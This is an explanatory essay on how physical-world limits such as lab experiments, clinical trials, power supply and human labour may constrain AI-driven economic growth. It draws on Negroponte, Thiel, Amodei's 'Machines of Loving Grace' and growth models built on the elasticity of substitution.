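# Bits versus atoms: physical-world bottlenecks as a limit on AI-driven growth

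## Where the contrast between bits and atoms comes from

In the economics of artificial intelligence, "bits" means digital information and, by extension, any work that someone can do and deliver entirely by computer, such as writing software or drafting a contract. "Atoms" means physical things and the work of making, moving, testing or caring for them. AI works on bits directly but needs people or machines to act on atoms. This raises the question of whether the economy would speed up if thinking became cheap and fast, or whether slow physical work would hold it back.

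Some forecasters expect AI to make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Others expect drug trials, power lines and building sites to keep growth fairly close to its usual pace, however good the software gets. Both groups use the contrast between bits and atoms, which is about thirty years old and originally had nothing to do with AI or growth.

### Negroponte's newspaper

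Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the contrast in *Being Digital* (1995), a best-selling book about the future of communications. One of his examples was the newspaper. Its staff conceive and build it entirely on computers, and the bits become atoms only at the last step, when "ink is squeezed onto dead trees" (reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database). Negroponte asked his readers to imagine that the publisher sent out the bits instead, and that readers printed them at home or loaded them onto a laptop or, some day, a thin, flexible, waterproof display. The news would then reach readers without a printing plant or delivery truck.

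Negroponte thought the shift from atoms to bits was large because bits weigh nothing, cost almost nothing to copy, and travel at the speed of light. He called the shift "irrevocable and unstoppable", and in another passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database he wrote that a company's future depended "almost 100 percent" on whether its product or service could take digital form. He also thought pricing would have to change. In a passage on the database's page about pricing, he wrote that nobody would buy a toy by the number of atoms in it, and that people should likewise pay for a film or long-distance health monitoring according to its value, with the bandwidth perhaps free.

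Negroponte also conceded that bits would not replace the atoms in a business with a physical product. Digital technology would help the business design, manufacture and market the product, but "the core business won't change". A furniture maker with excellent software, for example, still makes furniture. Negroponte's claim was about how information gets delivered, so he did not need to consider such businesses further. Growth forecasts do have to account for them, and much of the disagreement is about how much of the economy resembles the furniture maker.

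In the newspaper example, digital delivery still depends on physical equipment, a point Negroponte had less reason to dwell on. It removes the need to print and carry a new object for every copy, but somebody still has to make and power the laptop, the display and the broadcaster's transmitter. This hardly mattered for newspapers, since readers would buy computers anyway and one more article adds almost nothing to the load. AI is more demanding because every answer takes chip time and electricity, so a large increase in machine thinking requires more chips and more data centres, which need power and permits before they can run. The fast digital economy therefore can't grow independently of the slower physical economy that supplies its equipment.

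### Thiel's stagnation thesis

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, took over Negroponte's two words and used them for a complaint. Since about 1970, in his view, computing has advanced quickly while energy, transport, medicine and space travel have disappointed. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, a profile for *Fortune*, quotes him on the "enormous progress in the world of bits" that the world of atoms failed to match. The tag line of his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, is the better-known version: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." (The 140 characters were the length limit of a post on Twitter.)

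Accounts differ on when Thiel began making this argument. Parloff writes that he has advanced it in essays, talks and debates since about 2008. The introduction to The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026) dates his first public statement of it to 2011, probably referring to "The End of the Future", his *National Review* essay from that year.

The essay's most literal evidence is travel speed. In the passage that Growth Matters' *Peter Thiel* (2011) reprints, Thiel describes centuries of acceleration, from faster sailing ships to railroads and then to cars and airplanes, that reversed when the supersonic Concorde left service in 2003. He adds that airport security delays since 2001 have made the problem worse. He gave the Salient nearly the same account fifteen years later. The facts are right, but top speed is a narrow measure. Engineers still knew how to build a supersonic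 airliner in 2003, but Concorde was expensive to fly and too loud to use at full speed over most land. Its retirement therefore reflects cost and public tolerance for noise more than a loss of technical ability.

Thiel relies heavily on incomes as a broader test of technical progress. He told the Salient that rapid progress ought to raise productivity and then pay, and that it hasn't. Parloff reports his view that the slowdown explains why real incomes and wages have nearly stagnated since 1973, after rising faster in the postwar decades. Innovation Toronto's *Peter Thiel says the United States no longer cares much about science* reports that he said at a 2011 conference that median US wages had risen only 10 percent and that "incredible failure in energy" had cancelled out the gains from computing. Incomes seem like better evidence than Concorde, though wages measure technology only indirectly.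 Median pay can stall while output grows if most of the gains go to people at the top, and Thiel himself says that inequality widened over the same period.

In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he also argues that people were slow to notice technological stagnation because the tax cuts and deregulation of the Reagan and Thatcher years gave the economy one big lift, and the globalisation of the 1990s gave it another. That may be right, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because he can treat weak growth as evidence of stagnation and attribute strong growth to policies that hid it.

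Thiel tends to say that "why" questions have too many answers, but he does have a preferred explanation for the slowdown. He sorts the possible causes into "nature" and "nurture". On the nature account, scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and each new one is harder than the last. One of his own figures fits this quite well. Universities produce around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so if science now moves only as fast as it did then, the average scientist achieves 99 percent less. Thiel still leans towards nurture, arguing that people became averse to risk and science became bureaucratic and over-regulated. He thinks fear lies behind these changes. In an interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, he argued that nuclear weapons had persuaded people, after a delay of about twenty-five years, that science was leading somewhere dangerous, and that they were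 content to see it slow down. He considers himself an accelerationist and calls the slowdown a catastrophe, but he grants that the dangers were real.

Robinson objected to Thiel that progress comes in fits and starts, and that there were no flying cars but there was a communications revolution. Thiel replied that it is hard to weigh a smoother iPhone against a missing flying car, and relied instead on the general sense that the young will do worse than their parents. University of Washington's *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) extends the objection, arguing that small advances often combine into a transformation, and that the internet and AI already reshape whole economies, so it is wrong to dismiss them as mere "bits".

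Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* quotes a column that cites a complaint the management writer Peter Drucker made in 1967, close to the peak of Thiel's golden age. Drucker thought that economic development had "apparently gone sterile" since 1913. Apart from plastics, he wrote, the industries behind the previous fifty years of growth were already mature or nearly so by 1913. If he was right, an invention can take decades to bring growth, and the slow wage growth since 1973 is weaker evidence than Thiel thinks of what computing will eventually do.

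So the strong version of the thesis, that technology as a whole has stalled, looks doubtful. The weaker version, that progress since 1970 has been very uneven and the fields that lagged are mostly physical, holds up better. The worry about physical limits on AI-driven growth depends only on the weaker version.

### Thiel on AI

AI is an awkward case for Thiel because it is the most dramatic progress in decades and it happened in bits. In the Spectator interview, from December 2025, he expected AI to replace workers more than it makes them productive, and he didn't think it was big enough to close the US budget deficit. But he said "we would be out of our minds not to take it", because there was no other source of growth.

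He then described how an AI boom could raise costs for the rest of the economy when physical supply is limited. Regulation makes it hard to add power supply in what he called the "atoms part of our economy". If AI chips earn high returns on the electricity they use, data centres will outbid other buyers for a supply that grows slowly, and electricity prices will rise. Interest rates could rise too, because building the data centres absorbs so much capital.

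By September 2026 Thiel may have shifted somewhat. According to an AI-assisted summary in the online profile *Peter Thiel*, he told the publisher Mathias Döpfner that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation, now that people argue over whether AI is moving too fast. This is thin evidence, and even in the summary he still describes progress in the physical world as slow since the 1970s. His opposition to regulation has hardened. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, describes closed-door lectures that autumn in which he cast efforts to rein in AI as a path towards centralised control. He had long blamed regulation for slow progress in the physical world, and he now seems to fear that it will slow digital technology too.

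### Limits set by nature and limits set by rules

Thiel's split between nature and nurture helps explain what limits how fast AI can change the physical world. By "nature" he means that the easy discoveries are gone, but the pace of physical processes is a more basic natural limit here. Cells take time to divide, concrete takes time to harden, and finding out how patients fare after five years takes at least five years. Other delays come from rules and consent, such as permits, licences, mandatory trials and the agreement of people who live next to the site. Thiel complained to the Salient that a nuclear reactor can take 15 years to build instead of two. His figures imply that physics and construction account for about two of those years, and he attributes the other thirteen mainly to regulation.

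Natural limits and rules call for different remedies. Researchers can often get around a natural limit with better ideas, such as running a hundred experiments in parallel or finding an early sign that predicts the later result. A very capable AI might help a lot with this. Only somebody with authority can change a rule, so a clever argument helps only if it persuades that person. But a legislature can abolish a rule quickly, which it cannot do with a natural limit such as the speed at which cells divide.

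Many delays have both physical and human causes. Thiel would like to drop the requirement for double-blind studies, in which neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, and let people use any drug that is safe. Patients would get new drugs sooner, but the drugs would take just as long to work or fail, and without the comparison doctors would find it harder to tell a real benefit from a placebo effect. The rule exists partly because there is a natural limit on how quickly anyone can learn what a drug does, and repealing the rule would not remove that limit. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also separates physical from human constraints in his list of what limits the speed of AI-driven progress.

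### Complements, bottlenecks and explosive growth

Arguments about physical limits on AI-driven growth often use the economic terms *complements* and *bottleneck*, which laundry can illustrate. Suppose a household's washing machine takes 30 minutes per load and its dryer takes 60. Washing and drying are *complements*, meaning that each needs the other, so more of one helps little when the other is scarce. The dryer is the *bottleneck*, the slow step that limits how fast the laundry gets done.

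If the washing machine finished instantly, a single load would take 60 minutes from start to finish instead of 90. Over a long day of laundry, though, dry clothes would still come out at one load an hour, and the wet ones would pile up. The time for a single load is the right comparison for how soon a particular medicine could reach patients. How fast an economy can grow depends instead on the number of loads per hour, and speeding up a step that was never the bottleneck may not increase it at all.

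The household can buy a second dryer, if it has the money and the space, or substitute another way of drying by hanging clothes on a line. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, and the growth models' results depend on it. Cotton still takes time to dry, and the building may forbid running machines after ten at night. Depending on which of these limits binds, the dryer delays the clean clothes, caps how many the household can have, or no longer matters once the second one arrives.

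*Explosive growth* means growth in world output about ten times faster than today's, or roughly 30 percent a year. At that rate the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. After ten years it would be nearly fourteen times as large, rather than about a third larger. Such an expansion would require far more physical equipment, such as dryers, unless people were happy to spend most of their new income on things that don't require it.

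## Developing a medicine: experiments and trials as limits on speed

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, describes what the world could gain from AI if things go well, and covers medicine in the most detail. Medicine is also a good test of physical limits, because a chemist or an AI can choose a molecule at a computer, but finding out whether it helps people requires tests in cells, animals and patients, which take time.

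The essay's forecasts start on the day "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. It runs in millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. It has no body, but can operate laboratory equipment remotely or tell people which experiments to run.

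### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two simple answers to how fast such a system would change the world. He thinks the view that it would solve everything within seconds or days ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments. He finds it just as implausible that data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner, especially if they could direct work in the real world.

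To find the answer in between, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so economists say that the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei proposes asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much an extra unit of intelligence speeds up a given task. That depends on the task's other inputs, the complements of intelligence, and he lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

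- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow and respond, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater cleverness might not help much.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
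- People impose constraints, including legal requirements for clinical trials, habits they are slow to change, and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, because intelligence can find ways around many of them. An AI might invent a cell test that replaces a slow test on live animals, design a better particle accelerator, or help a government simplify its trial rules. Only the physical laws are fixed. The list of factors doesn't show how long these workarounds would take, so his forecast relies on a separate argument about how biology advances.

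### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. He mostly means broad tools and techniques, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine, which is his best-known forecast.

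He expects high returns to intelligence because of the history of such discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. Many projects succeeded with little money. Some discoveries came much later than they could have. By his account, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue many at once.

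This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. A scientist who has made one big discovery usually gets a better laboratory and more funding, which helps with the next one. Some of the 25-year CRISPR delay was also spent on necessary experiments, so a failure of imagination can only partly explain it. Biologists noticed the odd DNA sequences in the 1980s but only worked out in the mid-2000s that bacteria use them as an immune system. Gene editing followed in 2012.

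The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much. If the big discoveries account for half of progress and everything else continues at its present pace, ten times as many of them would make biology about five and a half times faster. Amodei gets the full tenfold because he thinks nearly everything else follows from the big discoveries.

### Why not a century in one year?

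Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical about a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same average rate as a hundred in one, so his doubt is about how soon results could start to arrive. Every experiment has a minimum duration, and researchers have to repeat some of them in sequence because they can't deduce the outcome in advance. More laboratories could run more experiments at once, but they wouldn't make any single experiment shorter.

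In an example with invented numbers, a drug programme takes ten years, of which researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for experiments and trials. The waiting consists of three two-year rounds, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the programme takes 4/*s* + 6 years.

| Change to the programme | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
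|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| The same, with two rounds instead of three | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| The same, with one round | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The same, with one round of one year | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, making it instantaneous saves less than five more months. If AI only sped up thinking, the marginal returns to intelligence would soon be close to zero. The big gains come from using intelligence to reduce the time spent waiting for experiments and trials, for example by picking a better candidate at the start so that fewer rounds fail.

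Running a hundred of these programmes in parallel could yield up to a hundred drugs, but with three rounds of testing, none would arrive before year six. Parallel work helps when most candidates fail. If each has a one-in-ten chance of working, a company that tests ten at once has a 65 percent chance of at least one success within six years, while testing candidates one at a time would take sixty years on average to find one that works. However, trials of drugs for the same disease have to compete for patients.

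Amodei thinks better drugs would shorten the rounds themselves. In his view, trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to show that a cancer drug extends life by a few months. Sample-size calculations support his point about the size of trials. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation among patients. A weak drug (*d* = 0.2) therefore needs about 400 patients per group, and a very strong one (*d* = 1) about 16.

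A strong effect speeds up safety testing less than efficacy testing. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, researchers can be fairly confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000, however well the drug works. If a side effect takes two years to appear, a six-month trial will miss it.

Amodei's main example of a fast trial is that of the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, arguably should have approved in about two. This was a favourable case because the virus was spreading so widely that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked. He allows about a year from start to finish for a very good drug, and "a few tries" to develop one. That pace would allow medicine to be transformed in 5 to 10 years, but not in one.

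### How far AI-designed drugs have got

So far, AI has mainly sped up the work that comes before human trials. One example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company's AI identified the protein TNIK as a target and then generated a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team took roughly 18 months to get from discovering the target to nominating a drug candidate. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the industry standard.

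Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it now takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and credits AI combined with automation. Laboratory robots can work overnight and handle many samples at once, which removes the gaps between experiments, but the cells grow no faster. The company also does fewer experiments, making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the robots from the effect of choosing better molecules.

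The human trials have proceeded at a more ordinary pace. A phase I trial first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase IIa trial that followed, in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, while patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres. The gain exceeds the 80 millilitres or so that doctors consider meaningful, but the trial split its patients into four groups, so the figure comes from about twenty patients or fewer. The trial was also mainly meant to check safety, so the lung results are promising but don't settle whether the drug works.

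The phase III trial, which is due to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, should give a better answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient, so the treatment period would run until September 2027 even if everyone else had enrolled the same day. On the company's figures, AI saves one to three years before human trials begin, but *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) puts the whole process at up to 15 years. The developers wrote in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that faster design doesn't matter unless the drugs pass phases I to III, and that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet done so.

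A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib is closer to reaching patients, although it is a less clear-cut case of AI design. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with help from physics-based simulation software, and Takeda later bought it. *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* (Chu, June 2026) reported that it had beaten an approved rival pill. *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (HCPLive, 2026) describes phase III findings from nearly 3,000 people that supported Takeda's application, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted for priority review. The agency should decide in mid-March 2027, according to *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026). So computer-aided design can lead to a drug that succeeds in large trials, but Takeda still had to run those trials.

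It is less clear whether AI reduces the number of failures. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase I but may lose that advantage later, and that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early-stage trial. This would make sense if AI is better at designing molecules that people tolerate than at working out what causes a disease, since phase I mostly tests tolerance and later trials test whether the drug has the right target. These drugs came from systems far weaker than the powerful AI in Amodei's forecast, so they don't refute it, but they do show that the reduction in waiting that his forecast needs has yet to appear.

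### Breast cancer screening and mathematics

Some trials take years because the outcome takes years to happen, even when the AI does its part immediately. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial of AI as an aid to reading breast scans in about 106,000 Swedish women. Interim results had already shown that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, which the researchers could measure as soon as the scans had been read.

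The researchers also wanted to know how many cancers the screening had missed. They had to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, so they couldn't finish until the interval had passed, however fast the AI was. With that count, they calculated that radiologists with AI had caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

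Mathematics has no such delay, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language without a laboratory, volunteers or permission. An AI can make a thousand failed attempts at a proof and lose only computing time, while one failed drug trial can take two years and involve several hundred patients. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence of how well an AI can reason, but much weaker evidence of how soon it will cure a disease.

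### Objections from both sides

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Amodei expects too little of AI. He says the essay assumes AI will stay slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it could become far more capable and numerous. With much greater energy production and better chips, he thinks AIs could compute answers that now require experiments. He also doubts that anyone can be confident that a bottleneck is unavoidable, since AIs could give it more thought than civilisation has ever given any topic. Others who share his view add that human-like robots could make experiments at least ten times faster.

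Amodei anticipated part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit how fast it advances. His reply depends on how much of today's waiting is unavoidable, which nobody has measured. Greenblatt seems right that much of it could be eliminated. For example, a good enough simulation of the human body could replace many trials. But researchers would first have to check the simulation against real patients, which takes years for a slow disease, so Greenblatt's argument looks stronger for the later years of Amodei's forecast than for the first few.

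The economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he sees human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints as more binding (*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). Amodei's essay contains a partial answer, that medicine has an unusually good record of adoption. Drugs are cumbersome to develop, he argues, but people generally use them once they exist, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight.

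By 2026 Amodei sounded somewhat closer to Cowen. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them and that "the pipeline will get jammed up". Like Thiel, he wants lighter regulation, at least for drugs whose safety and benefits are very clear. He also thinks regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is plainly the best available and can make a lot of money. He is less hopeful about poor countries, and pointed out that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio after 50 years with a vaccine. Cowen's objection therefore seems stronger for how soon cures would reach everyone than for how soon scientists would find them.

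### Amodei's growth forecasts

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about biology, because an economy involves more human constraints. His 2024 essay describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world grows by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He cites as a precedent the roughly 10 percent annual growth that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. The essay gives no growth forecast for the world as a whole.

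Amodei has since described the claim more broadly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that his 2024 essay had suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible, and he did not limit this to the developing world. He gave Patel the same range for "the economy", again attributing it to the 2024 essay. He also worried that growth could reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, while the rest of the world grew little faster than it does now.

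Annual growth of 10 percent would double output in about seven years, and 20 percent in just under four. Both rates are extraordinary by historical standards but fall short of the 30 percent that counts as explosive growth. Amodei doesn't derive the range from a model of the economy, so it is best to treat it as an informed guess. He gave Patel one reason for expecting a ceiling. The AI industry's computing capacity has been roughly tripling each year, and he doesn't believe the whole economy could grow that fast, so computing's growth would have to slow if it ever became most of what the economy produces.

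## Making software or office work free: what growth models predict

In the invented drug programme, instantaneous thinking cut ten years of work only to six, because the experiments took as long as before. Growth economists similarly ask how much more a whole economy would produce if AI made software, or even all desk work, free. Some of their models predict remarkably small gains, and the size of the predicted gain depends mostly on one number.

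### The elasticity of substitution

That number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch towards an input when it gets cheaper. If the price of office work falls by 1 percent relative to building work, and firms respond by using half a percent more office work for each hour of building work, σ is 0.5. If they don't change the mix, σ is zero, and the two inputs are used in fixed proportions.

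When σ is below 1 and an input gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of their spending falls. If its price falls to zero, its share falls to zero too, and the economy's output then depends entirely on the inputs that are still scarce. When σ is 1 or more, the free input can substitute for the scarce ones well enough that an unlimited supply of it gives unlimited output.

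Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. They argued that growth ends up depending on work that is essential but hard to improve, however fast everything else improves. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

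### The weak-link formula

Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the argument most explicitly in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They divide the economy's tasks into those that AI makes infinitely productive and those that continue as before. The first group starts with a share *s* of GDP. Once its tasks are free, that share falls to zero, so the share of the other tasks rises from 1 − *s* to 1, an increase by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

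In the production function that economists normally use here, the share going to a fixed amount of work rises in proportion to total output raised to the power (1 − σ)/σ. Working backwards from the increase in the share gives the increase in output:

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so making software free multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Workers receive two thirds of GDP. For office work, Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this share pays for cognitive tasks that could be done remotely.

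| What becomes free | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% (3.4 times the output) |

The table's 19 percent gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy is small, equal to about nine years of ordinary US growth. At σ = 0.75, though, the same change more than triples output. (Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent instead of 19, but their formula gives 1.19.)

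### Where the displaced workers go

The formula keeps the output of the other tasks fixed, so it treats office workers whose jobs AI has taken as producing nothing afterwards. In practice many of them would find other work and add to the output that had become scarce.

In the example, office workers and other workers each earn a third of GDP, and the owners of machines, buildings and other capital earn the rest. Suppose all the office workers move into the other human tasks and do them as well as the people already there, doubling the labour in those tasks. Total output then rises by 100 percent at σ = 0.5, instead of the 50 percent the simple formula gives, and by 48 percent instead of 19 at σ = 0.3. These are upper estimates, since a tax lawyer would need time to become a competent electrician, but they show that the simple formula can understate the gain by half or more.

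The omission matters even more when AI automates nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy where people keep only 5 percent of tasks, such as caring for a dementia patient overnight or rewiring a building. If all tasks start out equally productive and σ is 0.3, making the other 95 percent infinitely productive raises output about 3.6 times. If people had previously done every task and all those workers moved to the remaining 5 percent, each remaining task would get 20 times as much labour, and output would rise by a further factor of 20.

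That last factor is too high for the present economy, because machines already do most tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in US private business in 2023. People would therefore move from 19 percent of tasks into 5 percent, which gives a further factor of 3.8 and a total increase of about 14 times.

Jones and Tonetti's simple formula doesn't let workers change tasks, though their longer simulations do. But their most quotable results come from the simple formula. For example, in slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones wrote that infinite software would make "us" just 2 percent richer.

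### How sure is anyone about σ?

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, based mainly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. A meta-analysis of such studies favours 0.3, and newer work finds values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because, when machines get cheaper, firms also automate tasks that people used to do, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

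Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. If σ is below 1, the share should fall as computing power grows.

This makes a σ below 1 quite plausible for the past, but it doesn't establish the value precisely enough for a forecast. The studies measure how firms respond to moderate changes in price, and free office work would be a far larger change. The computer share is also hard to interpret, because better computers lower it while giving computers more tasks raises it.

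Computers' share of income may soon start to rise. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that capital spending by five large technology firms equaled 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022 and should reach 2.4 percent in 2026. If the share of income from computers rises too, either σ is higher than Jones and Tonetti think or AI is taking over new tasks quickly. Either would mean faster growth than the 2000–2024 figures suggest.

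Wachter and Wachter call it "highly uncertain" how strongly physical and intelligence work complement each other. They instead calculate how much productivity would have to rise for the firms' spending to break even. The result is between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth in total by 2030. This is a useful check because the firms are risking their own money, but firms have overbuilt before.

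### Simulating the next fifty years

The formula describes a single jump. Forecasting growth also requires knowing how fast machines take over tasks, which nobody had measured for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They infer that machines have been getting better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

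In the simulations, new ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output. Part of the extra output funds more research, which produces more ideas. This loop makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because σ is 0.3 and people improve by only 0.5 percent a year at the tasks they keep.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people has been 9.5 points a year, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe an economy once income is infinite, so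 the predictions for earlier years are more informative.

Another problem with the fast case is that its growth starts at 4.2 percent, while Wachter and Wachter put actual US growth at 2.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025. Its dates are therefore probably too early, unless AI produces a sudden jump in growth.

The projections also changed between drafts. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti projected output 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. By May, Jones's slides showed growth reaching 13 percent in the fast case. Peter McCluskey's July blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) dates that 13 percent to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2, so there seems to be a later draft than March's.

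In January, Jones and Tonetti warned that ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was the "weak link" in their results. In the March draft, if the true rate is half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their qualitative result, that growth accelerates gradually while people still do essential tasks, seems much more reliable than any of the dates.

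### Intelligence saturation

For Jones and Tonetti, the bottleneck is human labour, whether at a desk or on a building site. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu place it in the physical world. Their intelligence sector contains all the work that someone can do virtually, and their physical sector contains the work that needs a body, a place or a machine that moves things. A surgeon's work counts as physical, however much thinking it takes.

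Körding and Marinescu introduce the idea with baseball in a shorter piece, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. A batter with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls because they are out of reach or too fast. Likewise, better lesson plans help a school only up to a point if the number of teachers and classrooms stays the same. They call this *intelligence saturation*. It resembles Amodei's falling marginal returns to intelligence, but applies to the economy as a whole.

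In their model, total output combines physical output *P* and intelligence output *I*, with a σ of 0.6. In one simulation, AI capital doubles every six months while the workforce and the stock of physical capital stay fixed. Each doubling of *I* then adds less than the one before, and total output approaches a ceiling proportional to *P*. Near that ceiling, another doubling of AI adds almost nothing, while doubling *P* would double output.

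The gains eventually saturate, but the ceiling could still be high. The weak-link formula applies to this model too, and at σ = 0.6 its exponent is 1.5. Kording and Marinescu mention that 60 percent of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If intelligence work earned 60 percent of income, making it unlimited would raise output about four times before any workers changed jobs.

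The evidence for saturation is mixed. Kording and Marinescu cite a finding that cognitive ability declines slightly among the very highest earners, but this is a comparison between people and is little evidence of what would happen if millions of artificial experts were added. They also cite the decline in research productivity, which has been 8 to 10 percent a year. That decline could equally mean that the easy discoveries have already been made, which is Thiel's "nature" explanation and doesn't involve a shortage of physical inputs.

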